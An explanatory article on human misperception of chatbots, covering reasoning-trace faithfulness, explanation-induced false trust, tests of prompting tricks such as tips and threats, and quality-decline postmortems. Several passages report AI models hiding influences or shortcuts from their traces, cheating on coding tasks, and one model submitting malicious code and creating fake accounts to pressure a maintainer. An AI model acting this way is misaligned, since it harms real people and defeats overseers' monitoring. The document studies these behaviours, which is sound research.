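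*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that participants projected their own choices onto generative AI about as much as onto other people. Their predictions were on average much more accurate for people, perhaps because one person's choices are a better guide to another person's than to a chatbot's. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that even people who had read a model's answer, with its usual explanation, tended to overestimate the chance that the answer was correct.

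### Giving people a list of failures

If people are bad at guessing where a chatbot fails, they could simply be told. An earlier team taught people about the weaknesses of GPT-3.5, but found that this did not help them answer more questions correctly with the model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, thought that counting correct answers was the wrong measure, because someone may know that a chatbot will get a law question wrong without knowing the right answer. They repeated the study but scored people on whether they could say when the model would fail.

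Twenty people said whether they would use the model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, practised, and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large compared with the differences between people. No comparison group went through the questions twice without the descriptions, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because most of the crowd workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously.

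The descriptions also made some predictions much worse. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. With only 20 questions across 15 categories, each figure rests on very few. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to questions they did not fit. A description such as "weak at mathematics" is easy to remember, but the reader still has to decide whether it covers a question about statistics.

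A short list also cannot cover mistakes that follow no simple pattern. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who avoided GPT-4o for that skill would still have no warning about almost nine in ten of its mistakes.

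## Explanations that models write about themselves, and the trust they earn

When an answer doesn't fall under any known weakness, a user can still ask the chatbot how it got there. People did this with Replit's coding agent and the chatbot Grok after well-publicised failures. Researchers call a model's written account of why it produced an output a self-explanation. Many current models also write a reasoning trace before they answer, and readers often take it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

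### How a model writes an explanation of itself

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot to recommend a hotel in Lisbon, then asks why it chose that one. The model writes its explanation the way it writes everything else, one token at a time, based on the conversation so far. It may write that the hotel is quiet and close to the river. But if the model had given two hotels the same probability and the software had picked between them at random, the traveller got this hotel instead of the other because of the random draw, which the conversation doesn't record. The explanation may be true of the hotel without explaining why the chatbot recommended it.

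Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt self-explanations for a similar reason. A model writes an explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate information about how it reached that answer. Studies have also found that asking for an explanation changes how often models answer correctly, so a user who asks for reasons may get a different decision than if they had asked for the answer alone.

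Training can also reward explanations for sounding clear and sensible, because the people who compare replies for developers can judge those qualities but cannot see whether an explanation matches the model's calculations. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suspect that this is why models write such persuasive explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them, which can produce explanations that fit what a user already believes. Whether an explanation is convincing also depends on the reader. A patient may believe a diagnosis full of technical terms when a doctor would spot the flaw.

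Models can also give wrong reasons for success in other systems. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models try to improve the settings of two kinds of software and explain why each change should work. Where the real causes were mostly hidden, the changes often worked but the explanations were wrong, a gap of 31 percentage points. Where the causes were easier to observe, the explanations were often right but the changes failed, a gap of 30 points in the other direction. The explanations were coherent in both cases, so a reader could not have judged by coherence which were right. The size of the total swing, 61 points, is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91. A model's own workings are also mostly hidden from it, so the first result is more relevant here.

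### Reasoning traces as working memory

A reasoning trace has a better claim to be an explanation, because the model writes it before the answer and the answer depends on it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment to explain why a trace can still mislead a reader. A person is solving a problem in a room with a whiteboard, and every ten seconds their memory resets to what it was when they entered. In each interval they can read the board, think, and add one word.

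The solver would probably write down intermediate results and leave out most of the thinking behind them. They might use abbreviations or a private code. Someone who read the board later would see what the solver needed to continue, which could be quite different from a description of what the solver did.

A language model works under a similar constraint. If *S*ₖ is the text after *k* steps and *M* is the model, including the rule for choosing a token, then

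*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ),

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Only the text carries information from one step to the next. The model recalculates everything else from it. (Software usually stores some of these calculations to save time, but the stored numbers contain nothing that the model could not recalculate from the text.)

Levy and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One way to get the 42 is to multiply the first of the five earlier numbers by the last, the second by the fourth, and so on, then add the products: 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42. A shorter way is to multiply 14 by 3, a factor that depends only on the position in the sequence. A reader who sees the six numbers cannot tell which calculation produced the last one. A program could also add 10 to every intermediate number it writes down and subtract 10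 whenever it reads one. Its working would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and its answer would still be 42.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are not faithful explanations, but their argument supports only the weaker claim that a trace can serve its purpose without being faithful. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular trace is faithful. They cite several in which models ignored details of their own traces, and others in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant traces and still got correct answers.

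Developers often reward only the final answer, so training does little to keep a model's trace accurate. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could leave useless text in the trace. Suppose a model is being trained to decide on loan applications, and the reward secretly depends on approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Early on, the model writes that an applicant seems careful with money, then approves her. She is Canadian, so the model is rewarded, which reinforces both the remark and the decision. The model may then keep writing the remark before approvals, even though it has no effect on them. A broker who read the traces would think the model was following a sensible lending policy, when it was sorting applicants by nationality.

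Most people don't see the full trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary, so any distortion in it adds to whatever the trace left out.

### Influences that traces leave out

Researchers can test a reasoning trace by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the suggested option when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the trace contained an argument for the chosen option and no sign that the model had used the hint.

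Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention hints more often. The test also covers one particular omission, so a trace that leaves out the professor may still describe other considerations accurately. But readers usually rely on a trace to check whether something improper influenced the answer, and these traces were least reliable on that point.

Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's self-explanation with what researchers found inside it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The training text must contain thousands of descriptions of this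 method, which is a correct way to add. The researchers' account of the mechanism is also an interpretation, and more than one can fit the same network, but they tested theirs by altering the features and checking how the output changed.

Developers can make traces less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by its traces would have thought the problem was much closer to solved than it was. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

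Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to such pressure in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.) Whatever effect this had on the model's traces, a user who reads one can't tell whether it happened.

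A model's answers about its own values can also be a poor guide to its conduct. In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised actions against real people outside the test. In the most severe case, AISI (2026) reports, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran the model in simulated copies of the test. It frequently attacked even when, asked directly about the same situation, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

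Anyone who had questioned the model beforehand, and relied on its answer that an attack would cause harm, would have expected it to hold back. The model had not promised to, though, and people also do things they call wrong.

In the traces from these runs, the model often justified attacking by saying that the people involved were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues judged the arguments for this invalid, and it may not have been the real reason for the attacks. When the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. It should have fallen if the model was attacking because it believed the target was simulated, unless the model did not believe the statement at all. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications of this kind could make models harder to monitor, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour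 as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its trace.

### Problems with testing faithfulness

Researchers who compare only two replies can mistake chance for influence. Suppose a model chooses option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time, and a hint in favour of B has no effect on it. If researchers compare one reply without the hint to one with it, the model will still switch from A to B in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of such pairs. Omitting the hint from the trace would be correct in those cases. The Anthropic team corrected its scores for random switching, but Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise other tests that treat a single run as conclusive.

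They also criticise tests that delete the words an explanation names. Since even a missing comma can alter a model's output, a change in output after a deletion may have little to do with the meaning of the deleted words. The remaining text may also look so odd that the model refuses to answer. In other cases, models may give a review the same positive or negative label after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion. The explanation may then have been wrong about which words mattered, or the model may have used those words when it had them and guessed when it did not.

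These objections cast doubt on precise scores, such as a claim that a model is faithful 39% of the time. They matter less for findings like Google's, where the same measurement gave very different results before and after a change in training.

### What models can report about themselves

Some experiments suggest that models have limited access to their own workings. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a language model to predict features of its own replies to imagined prompts, such as whether it would choose a short-term or long-term option. They trained a second model to make the same predictions from the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, so it was apparently using information beyond that record. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

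Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this more directly. Researchers recorded the internal activity that went with an idea, such as text in capital letters. They then added that activity to a model while it was working on something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified the idea in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported one when they had added nothing.

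This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that models have no access at all to the processes behind their outputs, but it is compatible with the whiteboard account. A model that explains an earlier answer recalculates much of the internal activity that went into it, and later steps can draw on that activity. They don't have to, though, and in the experiment they mostly failed to. A user who asks why the chatbot recommended a hotel is also asking a much harder question than whether an idea is present, and cannot tell an accurate report from an invented one.

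Reasoning traces have a stronger record for detecting misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught many more attempts when it could read the traces than when it saw only the actions. As in Google's training run, penalising the traces taught the model to cheat without writing about it. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to hide their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing it down. This fits the whiteboard comparison, since a solver who needs an intermediate result has to put it on the board in some form.

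A trace can therefore be good evidence of what it mentions but poor evidence about what it omits. An employer should take it seriously when a model writes that it will fake the test results, but still has to check the results when the model doesn't write this.

### Stated trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

Researchers studying how people respond to such explanations measure different things and call them trust. Stated trust is how much trust people report on a rating scale. Acceptance is how often they go along with the system's output. Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong.

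A doctor might give a diagnostic chatbot 2 out of 7 for trustworthiness and still follow 95 of its 100 suggestions. If 80 of the suggestions were right and she followed all of those plus 15 of the 20 wrong ones, she would have rejected only a quarter of the chatbot's mistakes. Neither her trust rating nor her 95% acceptance rate would show this.

People's stated trust in an explanation can be almost useless for judging whether it is faithful. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) compared replies with genuine explanations to replies with unfaithful ones. People who saw one reply at a time trusted both kinds equally. Faithfulness affected trust ratings only when people could compare several replies, which chatbot users seldom do.

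Acceptance is closer to what matters, but higher acceptance is an improvement only if it rises more for right answers than for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment on general-knowledge questions in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* measured people's confidence in individual answers from a model. Steyvers and colleagues used the probability the model gave its chosen answer as a measure of what it "knew". If these probabilities are well calibrated, about 70% of answers given a probability of 0.7 will be correct. Participants overestimated the chance that an answer was right, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's probabilities did. The probabilities therefore contained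 useful information about likely mistakes that the model's ordinary explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. This fits the idea that people judge an explanation partly by how much work seems to have gone into it. However, participants did not have to act on their estimates, so the study shows more about belief than about reliance.

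### Eight science problems and five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues measured separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers, and compared several kinds of explanation that chatbot users see. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but few could solve the problems. One problem asked for the integral of *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *e*ˣ) from −π/2 to π/2.

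The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Everyone saw answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accompanied by one of the following:

- nothing else;
- the model's full reasoning trace;
- a summary of the trace, which GPT-4o-mini had written;
- an argument that the answer was right;
- arguments that it was right and arguments that it was wrong.

Each participant saw eight problems, four with right answers and four with wrong ones. Four of the problems were the same for everybody, and the software drew the rest at random from a larger set. For each problem, participants first said whether they could solve it. They then read the answer and the explanation, if there was one, judged whether the answer was right, and rated their confidence and their trust. Those who saw an explanation also said whether it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants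 earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The main measure was false trust. Among the answers a person judges to be right, it is the share that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged right / all answers judged right.

If someone accepts five answers and two of them are wrong, the false trust is 40%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
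|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

The abstract describes traces and one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative, because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. The introduction says they significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in the paper's figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than that group did, and about the same share of wrong ones.

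A separate table in the paper gives slightly different figures, apparently because it covers not quite the same set of responses. It reports precision, *P*, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, *R*, the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were right, the share of wrong answers accepted is *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*. For the group with no explanation this is 0.609 × 0.467/0.533, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 55% for the trace, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided argument and 47% for arguments on both sides. On these figures, the trace raised acceptance of wrong answers by only two points, which means very little with about 100 wrong answers in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the trace group runs from 44% to 63%.

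Palod and colleagues acknowledge the high false trust in the answer-only group and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones without help. This is plausible, but it also implies that the explanations helped somewhat. When participants said they could not solve a problem, 46.7% of their judgements were correct with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. When they believed they knew the solution, they did worse with the trace (63.6%) than with the answer alone (80%), although there were few such cases.

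The case against one-sided arguments is somewhat stronger. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided argument as with arguments on both sides. But this was one of 15 comparisons with the two-sided group, and its *p*-value of 0.017 would not be significant after correcting for that many tests. The paper reports no direct test of whether any other kind of explanation did worse than no explanation.

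### Feeling informed by a model that did not answer

Participants found the one-sided argument most informative about how the AI had reached its answer. They said it helped them understand this in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the argument without access to R1's reasoning. It received only the problem and R1's answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

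The published percentages imply that participants accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they found the accompanying trace helpful, compared with about 22% when they found it unhelpful. Part of this gap may exist because accepting an answer led participants to rate its trace more favorably, since they judged the answer first. An unhelpful trace was also a weak sign that the answer was wrong. About 56% of the answers that came with one were wrong, compared with 45% of the others.

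The false-trust figures also depend heavily on how often the model is wrong. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and participants had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would have been about 9% with no explanation and 7% with the trace. Such a model would probably mislead people less often, but they would also have fewer chances to notice that they were accepting more than half of its mistakes.

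People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, even though the objections could be quite general. R1 solved the integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as misusing a symmetry or forgetting a factor of one half. Reading such a list may simply have prompted people to check the answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to examine. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can then check the model's claims against the patient's test results, whether or not the text describes how the model works. The high-school graduates had nothing comparable to check R1's integral against, and even with arguments on both sides they accepted nearly half of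 its wrong answers.

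## Popular beliefs about chatbots, checked against tests and engineering records

Users also form beliefs about chatbots without asking the chatbots about themselves. Someone notices that a chatbot does better when offered money, or has done worse since last week, and settles on a reason. Researchers can test some of these beliefs by asking the same questions many times, and a company can check others against its engineering records.

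### Tips, threats, manners and roles

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton business school tested this on five models from Google and OpenAI in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025). They used 198 science questions from the benchmark GPQA Diamond, on which people with doctorates in the subject score 65%, and 100 engineering questions from another, MMLU-Pro.

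Each model answered every question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions. Some offered a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR. One said the answer was very important to the user's career. The two longest were an email saying the model would be shut down unless it was right in all 100 trials, and a story about an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment.

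Testing eight additions on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark. If the additions did nothing, about two of the 40 would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Meincke and colleagues found five significant differences on GPQA Diamond and ten on MMLU-Pro, so some of the additions probably had an effect, but most average effects were close to zero. The email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions because the models responded to the email instead of the question. The cancer story was the only addition that produced a notable gain, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the same questions by almost ten percentage points.

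*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered each GPQA question 100 times with each wording. Overall, the two wordings did about equally well, although GPT-4o-mini got slightly more questions right in most of its runs when the prompt said "please". An instruction on how to format the answer mattered more. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by nearly nine percentage points.

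Another popular trick is to tell the chatbot that it is an expert, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often recommend in their guidance. Knowledge at Wharton reports a test of six models on about 500 questions in science, engineering and law. Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Telling the model to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Models given the wrong expert role sometimes declined to answer because they supposedly lacked the expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. Roles do change the tone and presentation of a reply, so they can still help someone draft a letter.

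### Large swings on single questions

The effect of wording differed greatly between questions, which these averages don't show. GPT-4o's accuracy on one GPQA question was 61 points higher with one of the two politeness wordings, and on another question 63 points higher with the other wording. Luck cannot explain gaps this large, because with 100 runs of each wording, two batches would seldom differ by more than 14 points if the wording made no difference. The gains and losses cancelled out over all 198 questions, and nobody knows why one wording worked better on particular questions.

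The tipping and threatening tests also produced swings on single questions, from a gain of 36 points to a loss of 35, but these are weaker evidence because many could be luck. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 runs will differ by at least 28 points by chance in about one of every 15 comparisons, and the tests allow thousands of such comparisons.

A careful user can become convinced that a trick works even if it helps on some questions and hurts equally on others. Suppose that for half of a user's questions, the chatbot is right 80% of the time when the user gives an order and 20% when the user says "please". For the other half, the figures are reversed. Overall, the chatbot is right 50% of the time with either wording.

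The user starts politely and gives an order only after a wrong answer. Four-fifths of the wrong answers come from questions on which "please" does badly. Orders succeed on 80% of those questions and 20% of the others, so an order succeeds after 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of wrong answers. Repeating the polite request would succeed after only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The user sees orders work after about two-thirds of failures and concludes that chatbots respond to firmness.

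Changing the wording after a failure is good practice here, but the user's explanation of why it works is wrong. Someone who started with orders and switched to "please" would succeed just as often and would conclude that chatbots respond to kindness. To discover the mistake, the user would have to try both wordings from the start on new questions. Retrying a question where the switch worked would not reveal it, because the new wording usually does help on that question.

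In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing one of six emotions, such as happiness or anger, before questions from six benchmarks. Average accuracy barely changed in the three models they tested, though the effects varied more on questions about social situations. They then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion throughout. The program learned from the model's scored answers to training questions under all six emotions, and few users have comparable data.

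### Studies that found gains

Believers in these tricks can also cite published research. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes adding 11 sentences, including "This is very important to my career", to prompts for six models. It reports improvements of 8% on one collection of tasks and 115% on another.

Both figures follow from the paper's table of averages if one counts only the best-scoring sentence for each task. On the first collection, the original prompts averaged 51.65. The best sentence for each task raised the average to 55.24, but the average sentence raised it only to 51.98. Picking the best sentences after the test makes even useless ones look helpful, because when many are tried, some will often score well by chance.

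The 115% is the average of a 17% gain on prompts people wrote and a 213% gain on prompts software generated. The software's prompts scored only 2.39 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, so the best sentences more than tripled the score by raising it five points, to 7.47. The average sentence raised it to 5.20, so emotional sentences may have helped somewhat when the original prompt was poor. In a separate test, 106 people rated GPT-4's open-ended writing about 11% better with these sentences, a kind of improvement that multiple-choice tests would not measure.

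The advice to offer tips spread in a similar way. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reported improvements of "up to" 45%, a best-case figure. The research was *Principled Instructions Are All You Need* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023), which lists 26 prompting principles.

Offering a tip did help at least one model, however. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested models on 11 sets of short tasks, such as spotting sarcasm. Offering a $10 tip raised the accuracy of Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, from 41.8% to 52.6%, and saying there would be no tip lowered it to 35.3%. The same $10 offer lowered the accuracy of the much larger Llama-2 70B from 65.0% to 61.0%, and a $1,000 offer lowered it to 56.9%. ChatGPT's accuracy stayed between 78.0% and 78.6% whatever the offer.

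Other gains depend on how the researcher defines improvement. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) reports that threats improved replies by up to 1,336%, but that figure refers to an increase in formal language. The study measured features such as length, vocabulary and tone, and did not check whether answers were correct. Even by these measures, only 176 of 3,390 responses improved significantly. The "threats" also included deadlines and reminders that the model was the expert. A user who assumes that longer, more formal replies are better could easily conclude that threats work.

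The belief that rudeness improves a chatbot's answers owes much to *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). GPT-4o answered 80.8% of the paper's questions correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude. With only 50 questions, that is a difference of two correct answers. Dobariya and Kumar found the difference statistically significant over ten runs, but every run used the same 50 questions, so the result doesn't show that the difference would hold on others.

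The effect of tone did not last even on the original questions. When the same researchers repeated the test in February 2026, GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a larger study with the same main title, also used 570 questions from a standard benchmark, on which the corresponding scores were 81.0% and 81.2%. Threats such as "I will destroy you" changed some models' scores more, mostly for the worse. GPT-5-nano, a newer model, lost 11 points.

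Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested the same four models on 570 questions from the same benchmark. This time they told the models to reason step by step, and made all the opening sentences about the same length. The loss disappeared:

| Model | Neutral, May study | Threat, May study | Neutral, July study | Threat, July study |
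|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

The comparison does not prove that reasoning protected the models, because the threats had also changed. It does show that the same model can look fragile or robust depending on how researchers test it. Answer length still varied by up to 44% between tones, which matters to anyone who pays by the token. But tone may not be the reason, because the neutral opening asked for a single letter and the rude one forbade extra text.

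*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three other models on more than 1,400 questions. Very rude prompts lowered the accuracy of two of them in some humanities subjects, but the effects were mostly no longer statistically significant when the researchers pooled the subjects.

These studies conflict mostly because their methods differ. The largest reported gains came from choosing the best phrase after seeing the results, starting from very low scores, or counting length and formality as gains. Some effects are specific to particular models, such as Llama-2 7B's response to tips, but they do not carry over reliably to the next model. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so even the finding that tricks make little difference may need rechecking.

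### ChatGPT's lazy winter

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing tasks it used to do. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was not intentional. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* describes one popular explanation, the "winter break hypothesis", which held that the model had learned from human writing that people work less in December and was doing the same.

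Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a May date in its instructions and 477 times with a December date. The replies averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, a 5% difference that was very unlikely to be due to chance. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, someone else reproduced the result, but it was still not conclusive.

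Lynch's test supports only the claim that a date can change the length of replies to one task. Users complained about refusals and unfinished work, which a 5% difference in length hardly explains. Two dates are also too few to show that winter was the reason, since many small changes to a prompt alter the length of the reply. A stronger test would have used all twelve months and several tasks to see whether replies became shorter only around the holidays.

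The November update may be a better explanation. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* (Nagpaul, 2024) quotes a remark from OpenAI's chief executive that training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style and in how often they refuse. The new version may have refused more regardless of the month. In early February, while it was still winter, Altman announced an update that was supposed to make ChatGPT much less lazy. An update can fix a problem whatever caused it, so this does not settle which explanation is right.

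Inc. Arabia's *ChatGPT Is Showing Signs of Laziness* reports that some other users thought OpenAI had made the model write less to save money. Shorter replies would have saved money, as Semafor pointed out. This gives OpenAI a possible motive, but it is not evidence that the company acted on it.

### Claude in August and September 2025

In August 2025, a growing number of users reported that replies from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

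From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

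Such a small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends so many. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In practice the errors clustered, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so one programmer could run into repeated errors while a colleague noticed none.

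The other two bugs affected how the system chose tokens. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word. The other could make the system drop the most probable token. It came from a shortcut that Anthropic used to find likely tokens quickly, and an earlier workaround had hidden it.

Users were right that quality had fallen, and Anthropic's own tests had missed it. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so test scores barely moved. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs produced different symptoms in different places. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

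Anthropic says that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or server load. If this is true, anyone who thought the company was deliberately throttling Claude was wrong, though the theory was not absurd. A change in how server load was handled did make replies worse for many people, and one of the bugs was in a method for saving computing time. Users could have noticed a real connection between heavy traffic and bad replies and wrongly concluded that it was deliberate.

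### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The following spring, users of Claude Code complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

| In force | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Long waits, during which the program seemed frozen | Slightly lower scores in internal tests; users found it less intelligent |
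| 26 March to 10 April | Claude's older reasoning disappeared after an hour without activity; a bug then kept deleting it on every turn | Faster and cheaper return to an old session | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| 16 to 20 April | New instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 | A new model, Opus 4.7, wrote too much | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

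All three changes affected the deployed system and left the models' weights the same. Anthropic can therefore say that it never intentionally degrades its models, even though it lowered the effort setting on purpose. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but it judged the shorter waits to be worth it. It later called this the wrong trade-off.

A user who said in March that Anthropic had turned Claude Code down was partly right. The company had deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back to high, but most left it at medium. The loss of earlier reasoning was an accident, and the harm from the brevity instruction was an unintended result of a deliberate change. Users had no way of knowing that there were three separate problems, which throttling alone could not explain.

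Anthropic's checks also missed both problems. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Weeks of testing the brevity instruction showed no sign of harm. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they investigated the complaints with a wider range of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time.

### What people outside the company can check

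Many users doubted that the company's account was complete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes one who suspected that waiting times were a "convenient excuse" for cutting costs. Deleting old reasoning would have shortened the wait, used less of the customer's allowance and saved Anthropic computing power. The decision fits all three purposes, so it doesn't show by itself which mattered most.

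Others pointed out that the company's account didn't mention Claude Code passing some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. Users can see this only in detailed logs. Someone who noticed worse work on those tasks could be right that a weaker model had done it, regardless of what Anthropic had fixed elsewhere.

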